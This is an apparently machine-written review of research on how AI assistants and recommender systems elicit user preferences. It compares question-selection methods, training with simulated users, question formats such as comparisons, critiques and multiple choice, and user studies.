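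The paper scores responses on a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. CAPE averaged 80.8 and the reinforcement-learning model averaged 68.5 across four sets of medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. CAPE also reached the same score with 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions. Its model of users has about 12,000 parameters, while the language model has 8 billion.

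Most of CAPE's success in these tests came from its model of what people generally want and how their preferences go together, rather than from its choice of questions. A system that asked nothing and assumed that every user had average preferences scored 75.5, so CAPE's five questions added about five points. That simpler system beat the reinforcement-learning model on three of the four sets of problems. When CAPE picked its questions at random, it needed six to do as well as with five chosen ones. It remains unclear whether planning would do better, but this would be fairly easy to test, since with only 15 possible questions, a planner could use the same model of users without changes.

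*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) trained a system on real people's answers to the World Values Survey, in which British and American respondents had each answered about 130 items on subjects such as religion, immigration and trust in science. The system summarises a person's answers as a profile of 32 numbers, with a measure of uncertainty for each. It then scores each possible question by how much it is expected to reveal about the person's answers to a set of target questions, and picks the one with the highest score. Unlike ordinary information gain, this score ignores uncertainty about parts of the profile that don't affect the targets.

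The system stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the best first question's score. The researchers chose that fraction using data from other respondents. On the World Values Survey, the system stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 questions, having obtained 94% of the improvement in predictions that a person's full set of answers would have given. A standard adaptive test, of the kind used in education, obtained at most 42% at any of its stopping thresholds. The difference in accuracy between the two was only 1.65 percentage points, because even a full set of answers improves the predictions only modestly.

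VISTA's advantage was smaller with other people and a different questionnaire. On PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans about their opinions and their general beliefs about the world, VISTA had achieved 63% of the possible improvement when it stopped after a quarter of the questions. The standard test achieved 58%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This stopping rule detects when questions are becoming less useful, but it doesn't weigh their usefulness against the user's time. Because it considers only the next question, it can also stop too early when the remaining questions are useful only in combination.

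### When the picture of the user is wrong

The main weakness of all these methods is that a question's score depends on the system's picture of the user and its predictions of how they will answer. Errors in either can leave the system confident but wrong.

Suppose that the traveller to Lisbon is self-employed and pays her own fare. She says that the trip is for work, and the software assigns an 82% probability to her being an employee on expenses. If it then asks whether she has to arrive by a certain time, a yes will raise that probability further, and the software will book her an expensive flight. Bayes' rule can only move probability between the hypotheses on the list, and none of them describes a self-employed traveller. Planning further ahead wouldn't help, since every branch of the tree contains the same three hypotheses.

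Wrong predictions do similar damage even when the list is complete. The model in our example predicted that 10% of students would say the trip was for work. If 40% would, perhaps because many are going to conferences or job interviews, then 29% of the travellers who say yes are students, but the software calculates 9%.

*BED-LLM* writes new hypotheses as the conversation goes on, which gives a missing one another chance to appear, but they come from the same model, which may keep missing the same possibilities. CA-BED works from a fixed list, which is better suited to identifying a murderer among five suspects than to learning a person's tastes. It allows for poor predictions by moving each one towards even odds, which makes it slower to reach a wrong conclusion but also makes conversations longer.

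Tests with simulated users can hide these errors. If one language model plays both sides, the questioner's assumptions about how people answer will match the simulated user's behavior. *BED-LLM* also tested pairs of different models, and its gains persisted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR an internal model of the user that differed from the simulated user in the test. They also had people check the simulation. These judges agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic grades for answer quality in 41 of 57. That is reasonable agreement, but two language models can still make the same errors about people. VISTA used real respondents, but they had answered a fixed survey, not questions chosen in response to their earlier answers.

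Developers can measure part of the problem once a system is in use, because the system predicts the user's answer before every question. If the model gives a 90% chance of a yes to a thousand questions and only 600 of the answers are yes, its probabilities are unreliable, and developers can use the records to correct them. Answers that were unlikely under every hypothesis suggest that the user doesn't fit any of them, and that the system should write new hypotheses before it asks anything else.

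## Can language models be trained to ask better over a conversation?

Developers can train a model to ask good questions without scoring possible questions during each conversation, which moves the computation into training. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) timed both approaches on games of Twenty Questions in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*. BED-LLM's run-time scoring took 2,376 seconds per game, while the model they had trained took 39 seconds. The hard part is deciding what to reward during training.

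### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Developers usually train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several possible next replies in a conversation, and the training makes the model more likely to write the kind they ranked highly. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ranking single replies is why models so often guess what an ambiguous request means. A rater who sees only the next reply has to compare a complete answer with a question that hasn't helped anyone yet. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite some supporting evidence from a 2023 study, in which RLHF was associated with models asking fewer follow-up questions.

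Suppose five travellers ask for "a flight to Lisbon on Friday". Three want the cheapest flight and two want the earliest. The model can recommend the cheapest flight, or it can ask which matters more. If the travellers rate only that reply, the recommendation wins by three votes to two. If they rate the outcome one exchange later, the question wins, because all five travellers get the flight they want, instead of only three of them.

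Zhang and colleagues based their training on this idea. They took factual questions that had several acceptable answers and treated each answer as the one a particular simulated user wanted. The model wrote six clarifying questions, the simulated users replied to each, and the model gave its final answers. The training then favoured the clarifying questions that led to the most correct answers. Some models could also answer directly, and for these the training favoured the direct answer in a tie, to discourage unnecessary questions.

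Scores from 0 to 100 measured how well the final answers matched the ones users wanted. Llama 3 8B scored about 25 when it answered directly and 31.5 after learning from examples of clarifying questions. Further training on ordinary next-reply ratings left it at 30.9, while training on the outcome of the simulated exchange raised it to 36.5. For all three small models tested, training on outcomes led to scores 4 to 6 points higher than training on next-reply ratings.

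These models always asked one question. A version of Llama 3 that could choose whether to ask did so 57% of the time and scored only 29.1. Part of the gain from asking may not come from resolving ambiguity, because asking helped even when the original question had a single answer. The simulated users knew the correct answer. The researchers removed any reply that stated it outright, but the remaining replies could still contain hints that a real person looking up a fact couldn't give.

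### Rewarding a longer conversation

Andukuri and colleagues train a language model, Mistral 7B, to ask up to three questions about what a person is like, rather than which fact they want. Another model plays an invented person, such as the owner of a small bistro in Brooklyn who loves indie music. Mistral receives a request from this person and asks questions without seeing the person's description. GPT-4 sees the description and writes an ideal response. For each request, the researchers simulate ten conversations and train Mistral on the one that makes the ideal response most probable.

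After two rounds of this training, Mistral gave responses that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. When two other models played the user, the best figures were 65% and 62%, so some of what Mistral had learned was specific to one simulated user.

Two variants of the training failed. When the researchers trained Mistral only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. When they also trained it on GPT-4's ideal responses, it invented facts about the user, because those responses drew on details that had never come up in the conversation. Training it on its own responses avoided both problems.

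Better questions account for only part of the 72%. The researchers also had the original Mistral write responses based on the trained model's conversations. Those responses beat its usual ones in at most 57% of comparisons, and in only 50% once the trained model had gone through a third round of training. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to use the answers to its questions, which the original model did poorly.

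CollabLLM (2025), by Shirley Wu and colleagues, also trains a model on simulated future conversations. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), CollabLLM's reward combines task success, conversational efficiency and user engagement, and its tests included writing tasks with real people.

A model can also learn a sequence of questions by imitation, without a reward. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started from written profiles of people's tastes in films. Gemini 2.0 sorted the facts in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question for each one. The researchers then deleted the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. Each deletion gave them a training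 example that paired the incomplete profile with the question that would recover the fact just deleted.

After training on these examples, Gemma 7B started with genre and period, moved on to directors and visual style, and asked about things like special effects last. The profiles it reconstructed in up to ten questions were closer in wording to the true ones (0.68 instead of 0.40 on ROUGE, a standard measure of overlap). Keeping earlier questions in the profile along with the answers also made it repeat itself less.

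But the researchers chose the general-to-specific order in advance, so the model didn't learn it from which questions proved useful. The test also didn't check whether the longer profiles led to better film recommendations. A question about special effects counts as a success if it fills in a line of the profile, even if the answer would never change the recommendation.

### Rewarding each question

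A single reward at the end of a conversation gives little indication of which questions led to it. This may partly explain why the reinforcement-learning model in the CAPE tests asked two very different users the same five questions. Kriz and colleagues instead reward each question separately, based on its expected information gain.

Researchers trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model, to play Twenty Questions with animals. To score a question during training, they used a fixed list of 200 animals and asked GPT-5 how likely the answer would be yes, no or maybe for each one. After training, the model needs neither the list nor GPT-5. The reward also reinforces the reasoning that the model writes before each question. Letting the untrained model reason before asking lowered its success rate in every category. A model trained to ask without reasoning got better at animals but did worse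 than the untrained model on plants. The model trained to both reason and ask had the highest success rate on animals, and also on plants, celebrities and countries, which it hadn't trained on.

Averaging the reward over all 200 animals also mattered. "Is it an axolotl?" is a poor opening question that very occasionally wins the game. If the reward depended on a single game, this question would sometimes get a very high score by luck, but its average score is always low. The model trained on averaged rewards solved 43% of the animal games, against 34% for one trained on single-game rewards, although it did worse on celebrities.

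Gaps in the list used for training carry over to the model. When the researchers used 100 mammals instead of 100 varied animals, the success rate on animals fell from 41% to 17%. Asking "Is it a mammal?" had no value during training because every animal on the list was one. A system that scores questions at run time also does worse when a hypothesis is missing, but it can write new hypotheses for the current user, while a trained model has the same gap in every conversation.

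To see whether the skill carried over to another task, Kriz and colleagues trained a separate model on a medical version of the game, with lists of skin, nerve and digestive diseases. The model then put five questions to a simulated patient from MediQ, a benchmark of clinical cases, and GPT-5 chose one of four possible diagnoses based on the conversation. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 cases of skin diseases that were missing from the training list, and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from specialties outside the training. The gains are only four and five cases, which could be chance, although GPT-5 also gave the correct diagnosis a higher probability on average in both groups.

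### Does the training teach a model to look ahead?

The Twenty Questions models described so far learned only from the immediate gain of each question, so their training was myopic. Kriz and colleagues also tried rewarding a question for the information gained over the next K questions:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴷ⁻¹r_K

Here r₁ is the expected information gain of the question itself, r₂ is that of the question the model asks next, and so on. γ reduces the weight of later gains, and K = 1 gives the myopic reward. Suppose question A gains 0.9 bits and the question after it gains 0.3, while question B gains 0.6 bits and the question after it gains 1.0. With K = 1, A scores higher. With K = 2 and γ = 0.5, B scores higher, with 1.10 against 1.05 for A.

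The researchers first used a task that they knew required looking ahead. A patient has one of 32 diseases, and the model can choose from 25 tests. Only eight of these tests work for any given patient. One more test reveals which eight, but it gives no information about the disease, much like the hidden switch in Golovin, Krause and Ray's counterexample. The model trained with K = 2 learned to run that test first, and the model trained with K = 1 did not. The chances of identifying the disease were as follows:

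| Tests used | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| Three | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| Five | 30.2% | 75.0% |

These figures come from one training run for each K, but the difference after five tests is very large.

In Twenty Questions the benefit was much smaller. Starting from the same 180 game positions, the K = 2 model gained about 0.017 bits more per question than the K = 1 model over the next three questions, and the K = 3 model's advantage was slightly smaller. For comparison, the K = 1 model gained about 0.48 bits per question over whole games. In another test, the models predicted properties of a hidden object partway through the game. After five questions the K = 3 model was right 32.7% of the time and the K = 1 model 29.7%, but after twenty questions the difference had disappeared.

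Choosing each question greedily is nearly optimal in Twenty Questions if the player can always split the remaining possibilities evenly, but Kriz and colleagues point out that there may be no natural question that does so. If "Does it live in the sea?" leaves a dozen similar fish, a good next question will be hard to find, so a slightly less even split could be better if it leaves a group that is easier to divide. The same could happen with preferences if one answer leaves the system with several kinds of user who are hard to tell apart in words.

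They tested this idea by having GPT-5 write four possible questions at various points in animal games and simulating how each game might continue. Early in the game, the question with the largest immediate gain was also the best over two to five questions only about 20–40% of the time. After eight to ten questions, this rose to 60–70%. Each estimate uses only eight simulated continuations, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. They suggest awkward splits as a possible reason to look ahead, but don't claim to have shown that conversations generally need it.

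### Rewarding what the user gets

Pranav M R and colleagues designed a reward that is closer to EVOI than to information gain, and tested it on requests for images. They started with long, human-written descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into 20 to 45 details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as a short request. For example, one request describes a yellow caution sign on a tall pole, with two birds nearby. Its eight hidden details include the black horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky behind it.

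The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks questions about the request. A simulated user who has the full description answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes its own full description, which an image generator could use, and another language model checks which hidden details it contains. The reward is the share recovered:

reward = hidden details recovered / hidden details

The assistant attempts each request 32 times. A conversation that recovers six of eight details scores 0.75. If the average score for that request is 0.50, training makes everything the assistant wrote in that conversation more likely, in proportion to the 0.25 difference. A detail the assistant can always guess from the request raises every attempt's score equally, so it has no effect on training. An early question that makes a later one more useful shares in the reward, so training doesn't favor only questions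 that help immediately. However, it doesn't separate the questions that raised the score from those that didn't.

The researchers trained one assistant on patient users, who answered one question for every hidden detail. They trained another on impatient users, who could stop at any point and answered about two-thirds of the questions on average. On 78 new requests, the assistants recovered the following shares of the hidden details (the untrained figures in the last two rows are calculated from the reported gains):

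| Test condition | Untrained | Trained on patient users | Trained on impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Assistant free to stop, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

The first row shows that the trained assistants were hardly better at guessing, so nearly all of the improvement came from the conversations. Part of the improvement came from broader questions. Of the simulated user's answers to the assistant trained on patient users, 31% revealed two or more hidden details, although the simulated user was told to give one at a time. Only 1% of the details revealed were ones the assistant hadn't asked about in some way.

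Training on impatient users gave no clear advantage, even in tests with impatient users. The researchers had hoped it would teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first. One possible reason it didn't is that the reward counted every detail equally, whether it was a horse and buggy that defines the picture or the gap between two birds. This left less to gain from putting one question before another.

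The trained assistants also stopped too early when they could choose how many questions to ask. They got between 0.5 and 4.8 fewer answers per request than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. This isn't surprising, because they didn't control the number of questions during training. They never had to decide whether another question was worthwhile, and the reward included no penalty for asking questions that could have taught them to.

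### What happened with real people

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, meaning that they published their plan before collecting the data. It included 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph and wrote a request for an image that would match it. They then answered up to 15 questions from either the untrained assistant or the one trained on patient users, and stopped whenever they liked. The system generated the image only once, at the end, and the researchers offered a bonus for close matches. Each person had three rounds with each assistant. The averages per round were:

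| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Length of round | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity, final description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, final image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last two rows show how much closer the result was to the target than the participant's first request was, as measured by a model that compares the content of texts and images. Both gains were about twice as large with the trained assistant, and people answered 43% fewer questions. But the gains were small on a scale where 1 means identical, and nobody asked the participants whether the images looked better. A third measure, which compared the final description with the photograph itself, got slightly worse with both assistants, but less so with the trained one.

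The rounds were shorter only because people answered fewer questions; for the same number of answers, the two assistants took about the same time. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. For example, it tended to ask what the background should include, while the untrained one asked about the colour of the lanterns. One broad question can replace several narrow ones, but it takes more reading and writing, and the study did not measure how tiring people found this.

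It is also unclear why people stopped sooner. The researchers suggest that people felt they had communicated enough, but the longer questions may have put them off. Both explanations fit the data, and they have opposite implications for whether users would want such an assistant.

The effect with people was roughly an eighth of that in the most similar simulated condition, where training increased the gain in the final description's similarity by about 0.14. A likely reason is that the simulated requests had important details deliberately removed, while real participants wrote their own requests (median length 74 words) and had probably already mentioned the most important things.

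The study's main limitation as evidence about preferences is that participants could look at a fixed target throughout. If the assistant asked about the background, they only had to check the photograph. Someone who wants a picture for their living room has no photograph to check and may not have decided what the background should be. The study also covered a single task and compared the trained assistant only with its untrained version, so we don't know whether the trained assistant would do better than run-time scoring or a larger model with a well-written prompt.

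### What simulated users can and cannot teach

The case for simulated users is mainly practical. The two training runs in the image study used about 150,000 conversations. At seven minutes each, the typical length of a round with real participants, these would have taken about 17,500 hours of people's time. The study also shows that skills learned with simulated users can carry over to real people, who were helped by what the assistant had learned about what requests tend to leave out and how to get more from each answer.

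Simulated users are a poor guide to when people will stop answering. In the image study, the simulated user's patience was a random number unrelated to the conversation. Real people stopped earlier with the better assistant, which such a model can't reproduce. Pranav M R and colleagues propose making patience depend on how much important information the user still has to convey. Data from their human study could help set this rule, which developers could then use in thousands of further simulations.

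Simulated users can also make questions look easier to answer than they are. The one in the image study consulted a complete description and said it had no preference about anything the description didn't cover. It didn't get tired or misread a question. Montazeralghaem and colleagues found that the choice of simulated user can affect the results considerably. Their questioner scored higher with a simulated user they had trained on the same kind of profiles than with a Gemini model without that training, which sometimes failed to find answers in the profile. Training and testing with several simulated users would reduce this dependence, but all of them could still be more consistent than people.

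The most important difference for preference assessment is that all these simulated users have a fixed answer from the start, whether it is a fact, a profile or a picture. The training therefore rewards a model for extracting that answer, but not for helping someone who is still undecided, for instance by showing them two options and explaining how they differ.

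## What kinds of question can people answer well?

A simulated user can look up the answer to an awkward question as easily as the answer to a simple one. People have to work the answer out, and how well they do it depends on the format. Suppose a traveller would pay up to $150 extra to avoid changing planes. Software could ask about this in at least eight ways, with everything else about the flights the same:

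| Format | Question | Answer | What the software learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How important is a direct flight, from 0 to 100? | 80 | It matters, on a scale only the traveller knows |
| Standard gamble | One stop for certain, or a lottery between a direct flight and two stops. What chance of the direct flight would make these equal? | 60% | One stop is 60% of the way from two stops to direct |
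| Bound query | Is a direct flight worth at least $100 more to you? | Yes | It is worth $100 or more |
| Pairwise comparison | Direct for $520, or one stop for $400? | Direct | It is worth $120 or more |
| Choice from a set | Direct for $520, one stop for $400, or two stops for $340? | Direct | It is worth at least $120 more than one stop and $180 more than two |
| Attribute question | Do you want a direct flight? | Yes | Direct is better, by an unknown amount |
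| Critique | What would you change about this $400 flight with one stop? | "Make it direct" | The connection is a drawback |
| Free text | What matters to you on this trip? | "Not changing planes, unless direct costs a lot more" | Direct is better, up to a limit that needs interpreting |

No single answer gives the figure of $150, but bound queries and comparisons can narrow the range that contains it. If the software starts with a range of $0 to $400 and halves it with each question, four correct answers leave a range $25 wide.

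A rating is quick to give, but a traveller who answers 80 might be willing to pay $50 or $500, and another traveller may use the same number for a much weaker preference. The software learns even less from the attribute question, since nearly everyone would like a direct flight if it cost nothing extra.

Comparisons make the traveller weigh the connection against money. People make mistakes most often when the options are close in value, but those mistakes also affect the estimate least. If a direct flight is worth $150 extra to the traveller and they wrongly turn it down at $145, the software will set an upper limit on its value that is only $5 too low. Misreading the question is worse, because a traveller who overlooks the connection might turn down a direct flight at $40 extra, and the software's estimate would then be at least $110 too low.

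Boutilier's 2009 slides list several biases that affect standard queries. One is framing, in which the wording changes the answer. Another is anchoring, in which a number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Bound queries are prone to anchoring because they always contain a number.

### Asking about a few attributes at a time

Real itineraries differ in many ways at once. A *global* query is about complete outcomes, so the traveller has to weigh fare, class, connections, duration and delay together. A *local* query varies one attribute, or a few that interact, and holds the others fixed, so the traveller can ignore them.

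The gamble in the table is local because it varies only the number of stops. The answer gives one stop a value of 0.6 on a scale where two stops is 0 and a direct flight is 1, but this scale applies only to connections. If connections have a weight of 0.5 in the traveller's overall utility, one stop lowers that utility by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 compared with a direct flight. If the weight is 0.1, the drop is only 0.04. The software needs some global queries to find the weights. Boutilier's slides give two queries per attribute for an additive model, or eight for a flight with four attributes.

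When attributes interact, a local query has to specify every attribute that affects the answer. The traveller in the first section valued business class at 0.05 more than economy on a one-hour flight and 0.50 more on a ten-hour flight. If the software asks what business class is worth without giving a duration, this traveller will imagine a flight of some length and answer for that. The question should state the duration, but it can leave out connections if they don't change the value of the upgrade.

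Local queries can also mislead when people have no preference about the attribute. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes a student who wants cheap, unfurnished housing close to the university. A search tool asks whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no preference, but says "apartment" because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The best home for her is an unfurnished studio five minutes from the university, but her answer steers the tool towards an apartment that is further away or more expensive. Decision analysts call her answer a *means objective*, something a person asks for only because they expect it to bring what they really want.

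### Exact questions with real users

Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) tested regret-based elicitation on 40 people. The participants used UTPREF, a system that helps students find rental accommodation. UTPREF builds a partial GAI model of each user's preferences and uses minimax regret to recommend homes.

Boutilier summarised the findings in his slides while the paper was under review. Participants understood minimax regret and found it reasonably intuitive. The system reached near-optimal choices with much less time and effort than searching a small database, and satisfaction was very high. People accepted some types of query more readily than others.

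So ordinary people can use a system that asks questions with an exact meaning. But searching a list by hand is a weak baseline, and doing better than it doesn't show that exact questions work better than looser ones. The study was partly meant to test whether strictly valid queries for GAI models give more accurate results, and it led Boutilier to call the full procedure overkill.

### Reacting to examples

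In *example critiquing*, the system shows some options and the user says what is wrong with them. Viappiani and colleagues argue that this suits people who don't know the market. They only have to notice something they dislike, whereas abstract questions about trade-offs require them to already know how they value each attribute. They can also state their preferences in any order, which makes them less likely to state means objectives (preferences that only serve some other goal).

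The tool has to remember earlier critiques. Suppose the student sees a furnished room and asks for something unfurnished. The tool shows her an apartment 14 minutes from the university. She asks for something closer and gets one that costs 800 francs, so she asks for something cheaper. If the tool only adjusts the current example, it will return to the apartment 14 minutes away, and she can keep seeing the same two apartments. It will find the studio if it keeps all her preferences.

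People also tend to criticise only what the examples make them notice. If every laptop on the screen weighs three kilograms, a shopper may never mention weight. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add *suggestions*, which are options that would become the best choice if the user had one more preference.

Suppose the student has mentioned only low rent. The studio costs 600 francs and two rooms are cheaper, so the studio would need some other advantage. The researchers assume a 50% chance that she has an unstated preference about each of the other three attributes. If she has one, the chance that it puts the studio ahead of both rooms is 0.5 for type of housing, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furniture. The chance that at least one attribute does so is

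1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.49

This is the highest figure for any of the options, so the tool suggests the studio.

Viappiani and colleagues tested the method with FlatFinder, a website that listed about 200 real offers of student housing. One version showed the six best matches, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. Among 63 people who used the site on their own, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial list, while the others added 0.64. Both groups went through about three rounds of critiques.

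In a supervised study, 40 students used both versions and then looked through all 100 homes on offer. A choice counted as accurate if the student still liked it best at the end.

| Order | After the first version | After the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

The rise from 45% to 80% could partly reflect practice, although the other group got no benefit from a second search. The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first attempts, 45% and 72%. With about 20 students in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The students who saw suggestions first also took slightly less time on their first attempt (an average of 7:39 minutes instead of 8:09).

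With suggestions, students chose homes that cost about 7% more. The researchers see this as a sign of satisfaction, since people pay more for a home they like better. This is plausible, but a shop could use the same technique to draw customers' attention to expensive features.

FlatFinder's preferences are easy to state but have no exact meaning. A student might enter "rent below 600 francs, importance 4 out of 5". The tool adds up the importance of the preferences a home satisfies, so one preference of importance 4 counts as much as two of importance 2, a trade-off the student never agreed to. A home at 610 francs also fails the rent test as completely as one at 900. Comparisons and gambles require users to make the trade-off themselves, which is harder for them but means the software relies on fewer assumptions.

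Choosing from a shortlist is a good compromise. Shoppers already do it, and each choice implies that they prefer the chosen option to every other one on the list. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the system's best set of recommendations is also the best shortlist to ask about, or close to it.

### When the user's words are not in the catalogue

All these formats except free text normally use the catalogue's attributes. Customers who ask for a "safe" car, however, may be thinking of airbags or of good brakes. Boutilier's slides propose letting the user's own concept into the utility function:

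u(x) = r(x) + b · c(x)

Here r(x) is the value of the car's catalogue attributes, c(x) is 1 if the car fits this user's idea of "safe" and 0 otherwise, and b is the extra value of a car that fits. The system learns what the user means by "safe" by asking *membership queries*, such as "Do you consider this a safe car?"

Software rarely needs a complete definition of the words people use to describe their preferences. Suppose a traveller would pay $100 extra for an "easy" journey. Without this bonus, one flight is worth $400 to the traveller and the other $280. Even if only the second flight counts as easy, it is worth $380, so the software can book the first without finding out what "easy" means. If the second flight were worth $350 before the bonus, the definition could change the decision, so the software should ask whether each flight counts as easy.

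Learning a full definition by showing users random examples can take a very long time. If a safe car must meet ten yes/no conditions, a randomly configured car will meet them all about once in 1,024 attempts. Once the user approves one example, the system can change its attributes one at a time and ask whether the car is still safe, which takes at most one question per attribute. If users can start by naming a car they consider safe, the system can skip the long search for a first example.

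The system may also be unsure how much the user cares about safety and the catalogue attributes. One of Boutilier's strategies compares how much of the remaining regret comes from the unclear definition and how much from the unknown utilities, then asks about whichever contributes more. He tested these strategies on randomly generated problems with simulated users, who always knew whether a car fitted their concept. A real customer may be unsure, or may change the definition after seeing a few cars.

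Some words can't be defined using the attributes in the catalogue. Boutilier gives the example of a "cute" car, since people disagree about which cars are cute. For such features he uses collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's judgements from those of people with similar tastes.

### Open questions and language models

A language model can start with a plausible interpretation of "safe" or "easy", and it can accept answers that aren't in a predefined catalogue. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) compared open questions with other formats in an experiment with 388 people. Each participant had five minutes to convey which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address.

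Some participants wrote a paragraph. Others responded to GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), which asked them open questions, asked them yes/no questions, or asked them to judge examples it had invented. For the articles topic, two further groups labelled real examples. Everyone then judged a set of test cases. The researchers measured the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's judgements, and how quickly it rose during the five minutes.

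Open questions did better than written paragraphs on articles and email addresses, and about as well on stealing bread. On articles, they also did better than labelling real examples. Participants generally found interacting with the model less demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to answer yes/no questions or label examples.

The experiment doesn't settle which type of question is best. In the first version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) reported that yes/no questions did better than written paragraphs on every topic, although the difference on stealing bread was not statistically reliable. Each combination of format and topic had only 20 to 30 participants. Participants could also type any reply to a yes/no question. When asked about articles on politics, one person wrote that they tried to avoid the subject but sometimes enjoyed reading about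 it, which a form with only yes and no buttons could not have recorded.

The 2023 version also includes a case in which a general statement misled the model. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". On this topic, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information, though the difference may be noise. Concrete examples can remind people of cases their own rule left out.

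Free text moves some of the work from the user to the model, which can make its own errors. The traveller in the first table wanted to avoid changing planes "unless direct costs a lot more". If the model takes this to mean $300, it may book a direct flight for $250 extra, which is $100 more than the traveller thinks avoiding the change is worth. The traveller answered truthfully, but the model misinterpreted "a lot".

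A model that detected its own uncertainty could check with the traveller. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes the models of that time as weak at quantifying uncertainty and asking informative questions. Newer models may do better, but no model can tell this traveller's limit from the phrase alone. An assistant could use the open question to discover that connections matter, then offer a choice between $520 direct and $400 with one stop to find out how much they matter.

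### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions leave less to interpret, because the system decides in advance what each answer means. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding et al., 2026) tested them on users who wanted a particular computer program. Suppose Alice wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own, and many candidate programs fit the one example she has given. Earlier methods would have her mark the correct result on another photograph. The paper's tool, Socrates, describes a photograph of Alice and two other people and asks which faces should stay visible. Each option matches a different group of programs.

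Eighteen computer science students who tried both formats answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 64.1% of the questions that asked them to supply the result. The average times were similar, at 48 and 56 seconds. On image editing, where the scores were 88.2% and 57.9%, the gap arose because students often misidentified or overlooked objects in the pictures.

Examples worked badly here but well in FlatFinder, probably because FlatFinder's users only had to object to something in an example. The students had to produce a complete, correct answer, such as a whole table or a mark on every relevant face.

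Socrates also takes account of how hard a question is to read. Ideally, it would choose the question with the highest value of

(share of candidate programs that any answer would eliminate) − λ × (complexity of the question)

where complexity depends on the number of conditions in the question and its options, and λ sets how much simplicity matters. In practice the tool chooses the situation first and then the options, because searching for both together takes too long. When the researchers replaced the careful choice of situation with any situation that would tell two programs apart, the descriptions became 33% simpler and the options 39% simpler, but the tool needed twice as many questions. That test used perfect answers, so it leaves out any errors that people would avoid with simpler questions.

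These students knew what the program was supposed to do, so every question had a correct answer. When a question is about taste, the options may not include what the user wants, and the user may pick the closest one without saying so. An option such as "none of these", with room to explain, reduces this risk.

A system can also change the question format during a conversation. Pranav M R and colleagues describe A-MPQC, an agent for design tasks that asks free-response, multiple-choice and two-option questions. Because these formats take different amounts of effort to answer, the agent adapts to whether the user answers or rejects its questions.

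Easy questions may have a less welcome effect on what users do next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half first answered two questions, each with two options that spelled out an advantage and a drawback. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the question was whether to install it oneself or have someone else do it.

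People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted a recommendation unchanged, even when it broke a requirement. They were more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that a question covered than in the part that no question covered. For example, they could more easily overlook a missed deadline when the recommendation respected their choice of installer.

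The recommendations in this group also reflected people's answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of a more personal recommendation. Either way, a user's acceptance is weaker evidence of a good match than it seems. This matters most for systems that rely on critiques, because they learn about mistakes only when users notice them. An assistant could make errors easier to spot by listing the user's requirements beside its recommendation and showing how the recommendation meets each one.

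## What if users do not yet know what they want?

The methods described so far assume that users already have a preference for the system to find, even if they sometimes misread a question or answer carelessly. Many psychologists argue instead that people often form a preference while they are answering, so the question affects the preference it was supposed to measure. They call this *preference construction*.

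In *Value Elicitation*, Fischhoff (1991) quotes a survey question from a 1987 study that asked people to recall a time in the past month when they had tired easily, and to say what they would have paid to avoid it. Most people could produce a figure, but few would have had one in mind beforehand. Fischhoff notes that researchers in different social sciences make very different assumptions about which values people hold before anyone asks, so they can read too much or too little into the answers.

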